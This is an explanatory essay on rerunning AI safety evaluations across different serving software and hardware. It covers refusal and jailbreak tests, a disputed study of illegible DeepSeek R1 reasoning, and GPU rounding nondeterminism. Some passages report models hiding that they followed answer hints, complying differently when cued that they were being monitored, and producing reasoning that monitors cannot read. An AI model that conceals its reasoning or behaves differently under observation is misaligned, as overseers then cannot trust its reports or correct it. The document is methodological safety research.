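# Independent reproduction of AI safety evaluations on different hardware and serving software

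## What it takes to rerun a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests how a language model responds to requests for help with something harmful. In the simplest kind, evaluators send the model a set of harmful requests (the corpus), label each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and publish the refusal rate, which is the share of requests the model refused. If the requests use a trick to get around the model's training, evaluators more often publish the attack success rate, which is the share that drew a harmful answer.

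Either number depends on both the model and the serving stack, which is everything between the prompt and the answer on the day of the test: the prompt formatting, the program that ran the model, the numerical precision, the drivers and the chip. In an outside rerun, people other than the authors run the published prompts and code on their own serving stack. They may well get a different score even if nobody made a mistake.

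Following one prompt through one evaluation shows what a rerun involves. Banterhearts' *Cross-Backend Safety Consistency* (2026), a report from a project on language-model performance, is a useful example because it lists most of its settings. The project ran three small models on a single laptop graphics card, using three serving programs. The test prompts included 100 from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Judging by the same project's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, a typical one asks for instructions for synthesizing a controlled substance.

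### From the prompt file to the score

The evaluation script first reads its prompts from a file. An outsider needs the same file, which they can confirm with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes), and needs to know which lines the original evaluation used. Papers often leave out which lines they used. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) cites papers that tested on as few as 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and notes that in many cases there was little or no record of how those prompts were chosen.

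Next the script wraps the request in a chat template. A chat model only ever continues a sequence of text, so something has to mark where the user's message ends and where the answer begins, and different models learned different marks. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a page in the manual of a standard library for running open models, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which started from the same base model and use quite different control markers. For many models the template also adds a marker that opens the model's own turn. Without it, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying. (On a refusal test, a model that goes on composing the harmful request has not refused it, though it has hardly complied either.)

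The template also has a slot for a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. *Chat templates*, part of the manual for the widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness, shows both the template and the system prompt as command-line options, so two people can run nominally the same test with one option set differently. When Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out the system prompt lowered the success rate from 77% to 47%.

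A tokenizer then cuts the wrapped text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and control markers), each with its own number. The model receives only the numbers. Many models expect a special token at the very start. The template usually supplies it, so a tokenizer or engine that adds its own will produce two. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that the program Ollama did this even after they had applied the template themselves and switched on the option for raw input. Comparing prompt files would not have revealed the extra token, because it was never in the file. An outsider has to match the final list of token numbers, which papers seldom print.

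A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. An inference engine such as vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or Ollama loads the weights into memory, runs the tokens through them, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. Banterhearts ran 4-bit and 8-bit versions under Ollama and 16-bit versions under vLLM and a third engine, TGI, so "Llama 3.2 1B" refers to three different sets of weights in that report. The engine and the chip also determine the order in which the machine adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them.

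Someone rerunning a safety evaluation needs to match the exact weight file, its precision, the serving engine and its version, the optimizations enabled, and the hardware. Even a careful report can leave some of this unspecified. Banterhearts lists its vLLM and TGI software under the tag "latest", which refers to whatever version is newest at the time of download, so an outsider who follows its table exactly will eventually run a different version from the one used in the original evaluation.

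The decoding method is the rule the engine uses to choose a token from the probabilities it has calculated. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Evaluators also call it temperature zero, because the temperature setting controls how readily the engine picks less likely tokens. The engine appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next one, so a single different token early on can lead to a completely different answer. Banterhearts used temperature zero and stopped every answer at 256 tokens.

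Default sampling settings vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared popular implementations of one science quiz and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. Pape and colleagues found a default that is harder to spot in Ollama, which applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 unless the user changes it. The penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero in Ollama can therefore honestly report "greedy decoding" even though the software is picking the most likely token from altered probabilities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because a provider processes several customers'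 requests in one batch.

The finished answer goes to a grader, which is the rule, program or model that labels it. Banterhearts' main grader for refusals searches for about 15 patterns, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". The project acknowledges that this grader scores an answer as safe if it uses refusal phrases but still gives the harmful information. The project also had a second language model judge 5,616 answers from its safety tests. Agreement between the two graders was only 0.11 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With agreement that low, an outsider who substitutes another grader is close to measuring something different. If the grader is a model, the outsider also has to match its template, temperature and engine.

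The last step is to average the scores, which requires deciding how to count requests that time out or come back empty. In an experiment comparing providers, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed (for its public results it normally clears the errors first). Refusal tests have no equally obvious convention. A phrase-matching grader would presumably count an empty reply as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase, but a human reader would call it harmless.

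Many papers don't name the software they used to run their models. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from leading conferences and identified 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 that came without code, 36% named the inference engine. About 63% of the GitHub repositories linked from papers included a file specifying the software environment, though such a file does not always fix the versions. The study covered machine-learning papers in general, and safety papers may do better or worse.

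### Owning the weights, renting the model, or going through a router

So far the outside evaluator has had the model's weights, which is possible only with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Many people also use open-weight models through online services, because the large ones need expensive hardware. How much of the serving stack the evaluator controls is therefore a more useful distinction than whether the weights are public.

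Pape and colleagues sorted the 200 inference engines they could find in January 2026 on this basis. They counted 121 that users run on their own machines, 51 managed platforms, where a provider hosts the model, and 28 routers, which forward each request to one of several providers. Evaluators can report less when someone else runs the engine. Someone who runs it themselves can state everything in the steps above. A customer of a managed platform can give the provider, the model identifier, the date, the request settings and any revision mark the provider returns. A router's customer should add the routing policy, whether retries and fallbacks were on, and, where possible, which provider answered each request.

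An evaluator testing a hosted model has to trust the provider about whatever the evaluator can't check. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* audited public documentation from 13 developers and hosting companies and found that none fully linked the model it had evaluated to the one it was serving. Epoch AI also encountered ordinary faults: some providers cut answers off below the advertised length, and one received the same reasoning setting regardless of what the customer had requested.

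Routers add a further unknown, since two requests in the same run may go to different companies. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting an economics exam, cautions that providers behind a router may serve the same weights quantized, and its audit log lets a reader check who served each request. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used one provider for each run, disabled fallbacks, and confirmed from the recorded tags that no run had mixed providers. A result in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) suggests that such precautions are useful: one open-weight model, given identical prompts under greedy decoding, returned the same verdict by two routes in only 217 of 279 cases. That result covers one model and one pair of routes, and the task was judging evidence, not refusing harmful requests.

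An outsider testing a closed model can observe a difference but can't determine its cause. In June 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong sent 100 AdvBench requests to one Gemini model both through a router and directly to Google, as described in *the name is not the model*. The requests were sent by both routes at the same time, with the same system prompt urging the model to be as helpful as possible. By the median of eleven grading models, 57% of the answers received through the router were harmful, compared with 12% of those received directly from Google. Different weights, a hidden instruction or some other setting could each produce such a gap, and the user rightly declined to choose among them.

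### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

People have used the standard scientific terms for checking a result inconsistently. *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), from ACM, the main professional society for computing, defines repeatability as researchers being able to reliably repeat their own computation. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproduced when an independent group obtains it using the original authors' materials, and replicated when the group uses materials developed entirely separately. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes much the same distinction for all of science, with reproduction using the same data and code and replication using new data to address the same question.

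In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability", so a computing paper from 2019 and one from 2021 may use "replicated" to mean different things. It is safer to check what the researchers did than to rely on the term.

An outside rerun of a safety evaluation resembles a reproduction because it uses the original prompts and code. But ACM's full definition also requires the same measuring system and operating conditions, and the National Academies ask for the same conditions of analysis. A rerun that uses a different engine on a different chip arguably meets neither requirement. The two bodies also differ on how closely the results should match. The National Academies expect nearly bit-for-bit agreement in many reproductions, while ACM asks only for agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, provided that the main claims still hold.

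### Who reruns evaluations, and where they part

Academic groups such as Pape and colleagues rerun evaluations to study the method itself, forum users do so out of curiosity or suspicion, and government institutes do so as part of their job. The International Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its guide formally excludes refusal tests, but the advice applies easily to them. It recommends trying a small set of prompts first, comparing the results with the developer's published scores, and investigating any large discrepancy. Companies that deploy models have the most practical motive, since they are responsible for what their customers see. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards agency NIST announced draft guidance whose main intended readers include deployers. The agency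 also said there that consistent practices for reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

These people want different things from a rerun, and there are four main views on when to trust a safety result. On the open-rerun view, a result deserves trust once outsiders have run the same prompts and code on their own machines and got substantially the same score. Advocates of bitwise reproducibility want the computation to give exactly the same bits every time, so that any difference between two runs must come from a change somebody made. Supporters of exact-stack testing, among them Kadadekar (2026) and Banterhearts, hold that a score applies only to the stack that produced it, and that whoever deploys a model should test it in the setup its users will have. The case for controlled access draws on *What information should AI evaluators share?* by the AAIMES Network (a shorter name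 for the same International Network). On this view, only vetted evaluators should receive the most dangerous prompts and attack methods, even though the public then cannot check the result for itself.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. The first is what a matching hash of the prompt file proves, which matters most to anyone who would like to publish a hash instead of the prompts. The second is whether scores differ mainly because of settings, which a more careful outsider could have matched, or because of arithmetic, which would make the expense of bitwise reproducibility easier to justify. The third is whether refusals change more than other answers when the hardware or serving software changes. If they do, a company cannot infer from steady quiz scores that its model still refuses what it used to. The fourth is how far apart two scores can be before the second run counts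 as evidence against the first, and all four camps need a rule for this.

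## The case that a safety result should survive a rerun by outsiders

Safety researchers usually make claims about a model, such as that it refuses most harmful requests or hides its reasons. Readers assume these claims will be true wherever somebody runs the same weights, but the experiment ran on one serving stack. If a claim really is about the model, it should still hold when outsiders rerun the experiment and change everything the researchers thought made no difference. If it doesn't hold, the original result depended on something besides the model.

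The argument depends on the two deployments' faults being independent. Suppose, for illustration, that one deployment in ten has a fault serious enough to distort a result. A finding from a single deployment then has a one in ten chance of coming from a faulty one. If a second group gets the same finding on an unrelated stack, the finding is spurious only if both deployments are faulty. The chance of that is one in a hundred, or less if both faults also have to push the score the same way. But two providers running the same version of the same engine can share a bug, and then the second run adds very little. Agreement between the groups also doesn't test what they have in common, which is usually the prompts and often the grader.

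In principle, the original team could vary the settings itself, but only those it knows about. Someone who believes that Ollama at temperature zero is plain greedy decoding has no reason to test it without the repetition penalty. People can also overlook the effects of choices they made openly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports a team's audit of its own evaluation, which ranked eight model variants by how consistently they inferred the structure of a prompt. The full ranking did not survive the audit, and four other results depended on choices the team had not documented, including how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable.

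The researchers in that audit could find the problems without outsiders because all of those choices were in their own analysis, which they could inspect. Someone who rents a model can't inspect the provider's configuration. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that missing information about how a model was built and deployed threatens the conclusions researchers draw from it, and Pape and colleagues call the inference engine a blind spot in benchmarking. An outsider who uses a different engine or provider, perhaps only because it is the one available, tests those hidden settings without having to know what they are or guess which ones matter.

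The more an outsider changes in a rerun, the stronger the evidence if the results agree, but the cause of a disagreement is easier to find if the outsider changed only one thing. A single rerun therefore can't serve both purposes well. In the best-documented case so far, the outsider changed almost nothing.

### DeepSeek R1 and the unreadable reasoning

DeepSeek R1 is an open-weight reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Some safety researchers hope to catch misbehaving models by monitoring this chain of thought, which works only if the monitor can read it. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) tested 14 models and reported that the reasoning of R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often lapsed into nonsensical phrases, random words and stray non-English characters, although their final answers were perfectly coherent. Harder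 questions produced more illegible text, so Jose suggested that monitoring might be least reliable when people most need it.

The pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and doubted this. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's reasoning was long but fluent, except on badly configured providers, where it sometimes broke down into "token soup", text that looks almost like words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Jose's examples looked like token soup. Before running anything, nostalgebraist wrote that the problem would probably vary by provider and be largely absent from DeepSeek's own service.

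Jose's first reply suggested the opposite. He remembered that some providers had returned readable reasoning, but they were marked as serving a quantized copy of R1. When he filtered them out, he fairly consistently got illegible text. If that was right, the illegible text was the real R1's output rather than an effect of quantization.

So nostalgebraist reran the experiment and described the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026). The first discovery came from reading the code and raw outputs that Jose had published. His configuration allowed OpenRouter, a routing service, to use either Nebius or an 8-bit deployment by a company called Targon. According to the log, every request had gone to Targon, so the illegible text in the paper seems to have come from a quantized copy too.

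Jose had given R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with the multiple-choice options removed to make them harder. He sampled three answers to each question and had GPT-4o score the legibility of the reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text. By the time of the rerun, neither of Jose's providers still offered R1. Only two providers on OpenRouter did, Novita and Microsoft's Azure, so nostalgebraist deleted the provider setting and let the router use both.

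Many of the Azure responses had an empty final answer, apparently because the model ran out of room while it was still reasoning. This happened much more often on Azure than in Jose's run, where it was occasional. nostalgebraist set the Azure answers aside and reran the whole experiment on Novita alone. There was good reason to drop Azure, even after seeing its results, because an answer cut off midway is faulty whatever its legibility score. However, the result now compares only two providers.

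| | Reported in the paper | Recomputed from Jose's Targon data | Rerun on Novita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.30 | 4.305 | 2.280 |
| Standard deviation | 2.13 | 2.135 | 0.755 |
| Answers scoring 3 or more | 70% | 79.3% | 33% |
| Answers scoring 5 or more | 45% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Answers scoring 7 or more | 29.4% | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | | 23.1% | 30.8% |
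| Incorrect | | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On Novita, the mean score fell by almost half and no answer scored above 5. For the few answers that scored 5, GPT-4o's explanations cite convoluted chemical names and repetition, which are much milder problems than gibberish. A second version of the experiment, which used all the GPQA Diamond questions with one answer each, gave broadly similar results.

The first two columns of the table describe the same experiment, so they should match. The mean and standard deviation match, but the three percentages don't, and nostalgebraist could not reproduce them from any of the runs Jose had shared. The paper's figure is too low at the first threshold and too high at the other two, so the mismatch looks more like a mix-up of files or thresholds than an attempt to exaggerate. It doesn't affect the comparison, since Novita's figures are far below both sets. But outsiders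 can find this kind of error only if the authors publish their raw outputs, and finding this one took no new computation.

A more lenient grader can't explain much of the result, although the two runs were about six months apart and OpenAI could have changed GPT-4o, the grader, in the meantime. nostalgebraist looked through the Novita transcripts and found none that were meaningfully illegible, whereas the Targon transcripts contain passages that nobody could read.

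### Working out which deployment was faulty

This shows only that two deployments differ. Someone could still argue, as Jose first did, that the unreadable version was the authentic one, so nostalgebraist used the accuracy figures to choose between them.

Nearly all serving mistakes should make a model worse at hard science questions. If two deployments of the same weights differ in accuracy, the more accurate one is probably closer to what the developer released. Novita was more accurate than Targon, so either Targon's deployment had something wrong with it or, as nostalgebraist put it, Novita was secretly running a superior model. This reasoning doesn't depend on knowing the precision that either provider used. Both apparently served 8-bit weights, but customers have only the providers' labels to confirm this.

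The overall figures support this less strongly than the breakdown by question does. With roughly 300 answers on each side, chance could easily produce the four-point rise in correct answers. The fall in incorrect answers, from 40.3% to 28.8%, is about three times its standard error, but that assumes the answers are independent, and three answers to the same question are not. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, with an average score of 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Some of that gap comes from selection, because choosing the questions where Targon did worst will make almost any second run look better. But if the two deployments had been equivalent, the second run should also have produced some gibberish, and it produced none.

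The figures don't show what the fault was. Jose mentioned that a low temperature makes R1's reasoning more legible, and Epoch AI's tests show that providers don't always apply the settings a customer asks for. If Novita used a lower temperature than Targon, that might explain some of the improvement in both legibility and accuracy. It's equally possible that Targon had a bug in its engine or used the wrong chat template. Finding out would require examining Targon's deployment, which is no longer available.

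### What Jose conceded and what he still defends

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad inference setups had contaminated his results, leaving the paper without good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he had relied on OpenRouter's labels when he should have run capability tests on several providers to see which was serving the model properly. He also mentioned other feedback that the grader gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem. In hindsight, he felt the work should have been a blog post about a subset of the results.

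Jose still found it interesting that models seem to get some use out of illegible reasoning. The paper's main test of this cut the reasoning off once it became illegible, which lowered accuracy by 53%. That test used QwQ, a Qwen model that nostalgebraist did not rerun. Jose thought the results for Qwen models were less sensitive to the provider, but he said he wasn't confident.

Jose also disputed nostalgebraist's inference from the accuracy figures that the illegible text was not helping R1 reach the right answer. He replied that such text could help the model and still be worse than the legible reasoning it might have produced instead. A model that can use text its monitors can't read would be worrying even if plain English would have worked better. nostalgebraist agreed, and explained that the claim had only been about the comparison with legible reasoning. To test whether the illegible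 text helps at all, one would have to stop the model where the text becomes illegible and see whether the answer gets worse, and nostalgebraist had not tried that on R1.

The claim that R1 often reasons illegibly has therefore lost most of its support. The broader claims about reasoning models have lost one of their main examples but are otherwise about as well supported as before. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post by another outsider on the same forum, also describes difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models.

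This is close to an ideal case for the open-rerun view. Jose knew that providers differed and had tried to control for this by using their labels. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so peer review had not caught the problem. Someone with the published code and access to a different provider found it, and the author agreed.

### When the outsider's stack is the faulty one

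The rerun in this case could easily have gone wrong. If OpenRouter had offered only Azure, an outsider running Jose's code would have collected many truncated responses, and a less careful one might have published the results GPT-4o produced from them. An outsider's stack has hidden settings too, so when two runs disagree, the second isn't necessarily correct.

Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, an outsider's attempt to repeat the study, found very little of this. The trained model mostly answered with code, and the grader marked the code as misaligned because it contained security holes. Once the outsider filtered out the code, the difference from a model trained on secure code largely disappeared. The outsider suggests that the training method may have suppressed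 the effect, since the original experiments on open models used 16-bit training and the replication used a 4-bit method. Because this was a training study, the outsider also had more to get wrong than someone who only runs a finished model. The result is some evidence that the effect is fragile, but only weak evidence that Betley and colleagues were mistaken, because the outsider did not reproduce their setup.

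*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team that would rerun safety papers full time, concedes that a replication is "just as dubious as the paper itself". When a replication fails, the team intends to contact the original authors and try to isolate the cause. If it can't find one, it will publish what it tried and admit that the implications are unclear. If the two sides still disagree, it will include the authors' comments.

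Another practical safeguard is to match the original result before changing anything. Arav Dhoot (2026) did this in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, which repeated a study by Emmons and colleagues that slipped hints about the answer into test questions for Google's Gemini models. In the original study, the models often followed simple hints without admitting it. They rarely followed hints that took some computation to decode, and when they did, they worked through the decoding openly. Dhoot wanted to use only questions that each model could already answer, a filter the original study had not applied. Without the filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the complex hints at close to the published rate, and adding the filter cut that rate by about half. If Dhoot had reported only the filtered figure, readers might have concluded that the original was wrong by a factor of two. The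 two figures together show that the setup works and that the filter accounts for the difference.

nostalgebraist took a similar precaution by running Jose's analysis script on Jose's own Targon data, which produced a chart closely matching the one in the paper. So the analysis was working. Nobody could run the equivalent check on the deployment.

### No official deployment left to compare with

The obvious way to settle a disagreement between two providers' results is to run the same test on the developer's own service. nostalgebraist pointed out that an official DeepSeek deployment would be the only "gold standard" available, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its service. Targon and Nebius had also dropped the model. Within months of the original run, an outsider could no longer repeat it on the same provider or compare it with the developer's version.

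Open weights reduce the problem, because anyone with enough graphics cards can still download R1 and serve it carefully. But this would be one more third-party deployment with its own hidden settings. If its results agreed with Novita's, that would strengthen the case against Targon, but the deployment could not show how DeepSeek itself had served the model. The problem is worse for closed models, because outsiders cannot run them once the developer withdraws them.

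Accuracy was an imperfect substitute for the missing reference. Jose had removed the answer options from the questions, so neither provider's accuracy could be compared with published GPQA scores for R1. nostalgebraist could show that Novita did better than Targon, but not that Novita did as well as it should. Running an unmodified quiz with a published score on each provider before the main experiment would have shown whether it did, and Jose says he should have done more or less this.

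Refusal tests need such a check even more. Science questions have right answers, so a drop in accuracy is a sign of damage, but damage can move a refusal rate in either direction. A badly served model might refuse less because it has lost some of its safety training, or more because it no longer understands the request. If two outsiders get refusal rates of 80% and 90% from the same weights, they can't tell from the rates alone whose deployment is broken. They would have to run a capability test on both, and even that would miss a fault that affects refusals but not capability scores.

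### The reruns that agree

One dramatic failure doesn't show how often safety results fail to replicate. Estimating that rate requires knowing how many people reran a paper, got the same answer and didn't report it. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* predicts that most replications will find that everything works, with at most a couple of very minor issues. Researchers have little incentive to write that up, and the computing alone can cost thousands of dollars. The published record therefore probably overrepresents failures.

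People who try to replicate safety results give a more negative picture, but their accounts are hard to assess. The forum user zroe1 reported that several well-received safety papers were difficult to replicate, and that one of them was "mostly false" and got its good statistics from a very specific evaluation setup. zroe1 declined to name the paper, so nobody else can check the claim. A commenter reasonably asked whether zroe1 had written to its authors to find out if some important detail was missing.

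Not everyone accepts that there is a shortage of replications. In the discussion under *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, one reader suggested that AI companies presumably test a safety technique themselves before adopting it, and that any finding people rely on heavily will attract critics anyway. The plan's author doubted that companies run these tests and said that even if they do, they don't publish the results. The author also thought it a bad idea to delay replication until a lot of other work depends on a finding. When asked for a case where early replication would have helped, the author cited an adversarial training paper from the safety organisation Redwood Research, whose authors later acknowledged that parts of the original write-up were misleading. That is a single, old example, and the R1 case is arguably a better one, since people were already citing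 Jose's results in arguments about whether reasoning models become illegible by default.

Some reruns that agree with the original result do get published, including Dhoot's. All 11 models in that rerun, drawn from six families, followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and complex hints added at most five percentage points of concealed following. This was a useful independent check because the original finding came only from Gemini models and could have been peculiar to them. On a larger scale, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, remeasured 30 published attack success rates. Their results averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published figures, although individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. They gave a second attempt only to reruns that fell more than 10 points short, so some of the average agreement comes from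 that procedure.

Researchers can also get the same result and disagree about what it means. Koorndijk reported in 2025 that a model complied with requests at different rates depending on cues about whether it was being monitored, which might suggest strategic deception. *Replication of Koorndijk (2025)* found the same effect, but larger. However, replacing the labels in the prompt with meaningless tokens shrank or removed the gap in most models, so the models may have been reacting only to particular words. A rerun limited to the original prompts would have counted as a success without revealing this. Koorndijk presumably thought the exact wording of the labels didn't matter, and on the open-rerun view, outsiders should change the details that the original researcher assumed were irrelevant. Advocates of open reruns therefore need people to vary the prompts as well as the machines, even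 though a failed rerun is harder to interpret when both have changed.

Checking a hash of the corpus before a rerun would help outsiders confirm that they have the same prompts as the original study. No published outside rerun of a safety result seems to have started this way, and neither nostalgebraist nor Dhoot mentions doing so. It probably made no difference in the R1 case, since nostalgebraist ran Jose's own code and had Jose's transcripts for comparison. But an outsider who has only a paper and a dataset's name may spend a long time looking for a fault in the serving stack when the two groups used different prompts.

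## The case for making the computation identical bit for bit

When an outsider's score differs from the published one, someone has to find out why, and in the R1 case nobody could. Bitwise reproducibility would make that search much shorter, because the two sides could restore the original settings one at a time until the results matched exactly.

Ordinary serving software gives slightly different results from run to run, so people can blame noise for almost any discrepancy. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, describe an example from a comparison of answers across different graphics chips (GPUs). The chat template for Llama 3.2 writes the current date into the system prompt, so runs on different days used different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6% of answers diverged in comparisons that should have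 shown no divergence. This is easy to notice in a system designed to give identical answers. With ordinary arithmetic, the same model's answers differed between chips on 31% to 87% of problems anyway, so an evaluator could easily have attributed the effect of the date to the hardware.

### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1008, which it rounds to 1010. The order of addition changed the result, although the machine rounded correctly in both cases.

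Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format precise to only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding each small number to 1 in turn leaves the total at 1. Adding the small numbers together first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer for these numbers, though not for every set of numbers.

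Producing one token takes billions of additions, and small differences in rounding slightly change the probability of each possible next token. Under greedy decoding, these changes affect the output only when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the engine appended "know". On another setup, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the engine appended "have". After that, the two runs were continuing different texts, and no mechanism exists to make them match again.

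Near-ties are rare, but long answers have many chances to reach one. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million token choices and found that at about 1% of them, the top token was less than roughly 10% more probable than the runner-up. Moving the computation to another GPU typically changed the ratio between the two by about 6%. A rough calculation from their figures puts the chance of a switch at around 0.3% per token. Over 256 tokens, the length at which Banterhearts cut its answers off, the answer is slightly more likely than not to change somewhere. (Cooper and colleagues' more careful version of this calculation typically overestimated the measured divergence by about half.)

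### Why a busy server gives varying answers

A common explanation for this variation is random timing. A GPU does many additions at once on separate cores, and if it combines the partial results in the order the cores finish, the rounding will vary unpredictably. Yuan and colleagues say this order depends on how the GPU schedules its threads.

Horace He disputed this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A short program in the post multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical bits each time, even though the GPU does the work in parallel. According to the post, running a language model normally involves no additions whose order depends on timing, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return exactly the same answers.

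A user who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers because more people were using the service the second time. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on traffic. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide their work differently for different batch sizes. When there are many requests, each core can take one request and add up its numbers from start to finish. When there are few, many cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits a single request's sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, which can change the answer.

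The remedy proposed by He is batch invariance, which means using kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way is to use one configuration for every size, which ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library. Attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, is harder because the sum grows with the text and usually has to be split to run fast. The proposed method fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. It would divide 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas a standard kernel might use four pieces of 250, or a different number of pieces, depending on how many cores it had to fill.

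To test this, He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the other differences appeared later. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

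That result comes from one prompt and one model, but later work supports the explanation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran a range of models on rented NVIDIA GPUs with unmodified software and got identical bits whenever the setup and the batch size were the same. The contents of the other requests in the batch never made a difference. Random timing did cause variation in a few cases, all with models whose weights were quantized to integers. One kernel for unpacking such weights adds its results in whatever order they arrive, and switching to a different kernel removed the variation. An evaluator who tests a quantized model may therefore have to deal with both batch size and random timing.

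### Changing the chip or the number of chips

Batch-invariant kernels prevent other people's requests from affecting a model's output. They don't make different kinds of GPU produce identical results, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) treats the number of GPUs sharing a model as another problem those kernels hadn't solved. An outside rerun is likely to use a different kind or number of GPUs.

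Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS paper. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming tests, with both greedy decoding and random sampling. The greedy runs covered 12 setups, which varied the type of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). In BF16, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems diverged somewhere among the 12 setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

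The same reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the 500-problem set, the standard deviation was about one point, even though nearly all the answers changed. Most of the changes must have cancelled out or left the final result unchanged.

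Safety tests with 40 or 50 prompts are closer in size to AIME than to the larger set, so rounding could noticeably change their scores. But a refusal is usually much shorter than a chain of mathematical reasoning, so it has fewer tokens at which runs can diverge. The two models in the study that don't write out long reasoning had steadier scores, with standard deviations of just under two points on AIME.

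Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for evaluators who use greedy decoding and a single run. FP32 doubles memory use and running time, so they also built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before using them. Fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged under LayerCast, and it used 34% less memory than FP32. Evaluators with enough computing power can instead sample several answers to each question at a temperature above zero and report the average with error bars.

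Higher precision makes disagreements rarer but doesn't rule them out. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four tests across three generations of NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. In BF16, the answer text differed between at least two of the chips on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test. LayerCast, which computes at higher precision, reduced this to 0.51% or less. They also found that cutting the rounding noise tenfold cuts the number of switched tokens tenfold, with no threshold below which the switches stop, so only identical arithmetic can guarantee a match.

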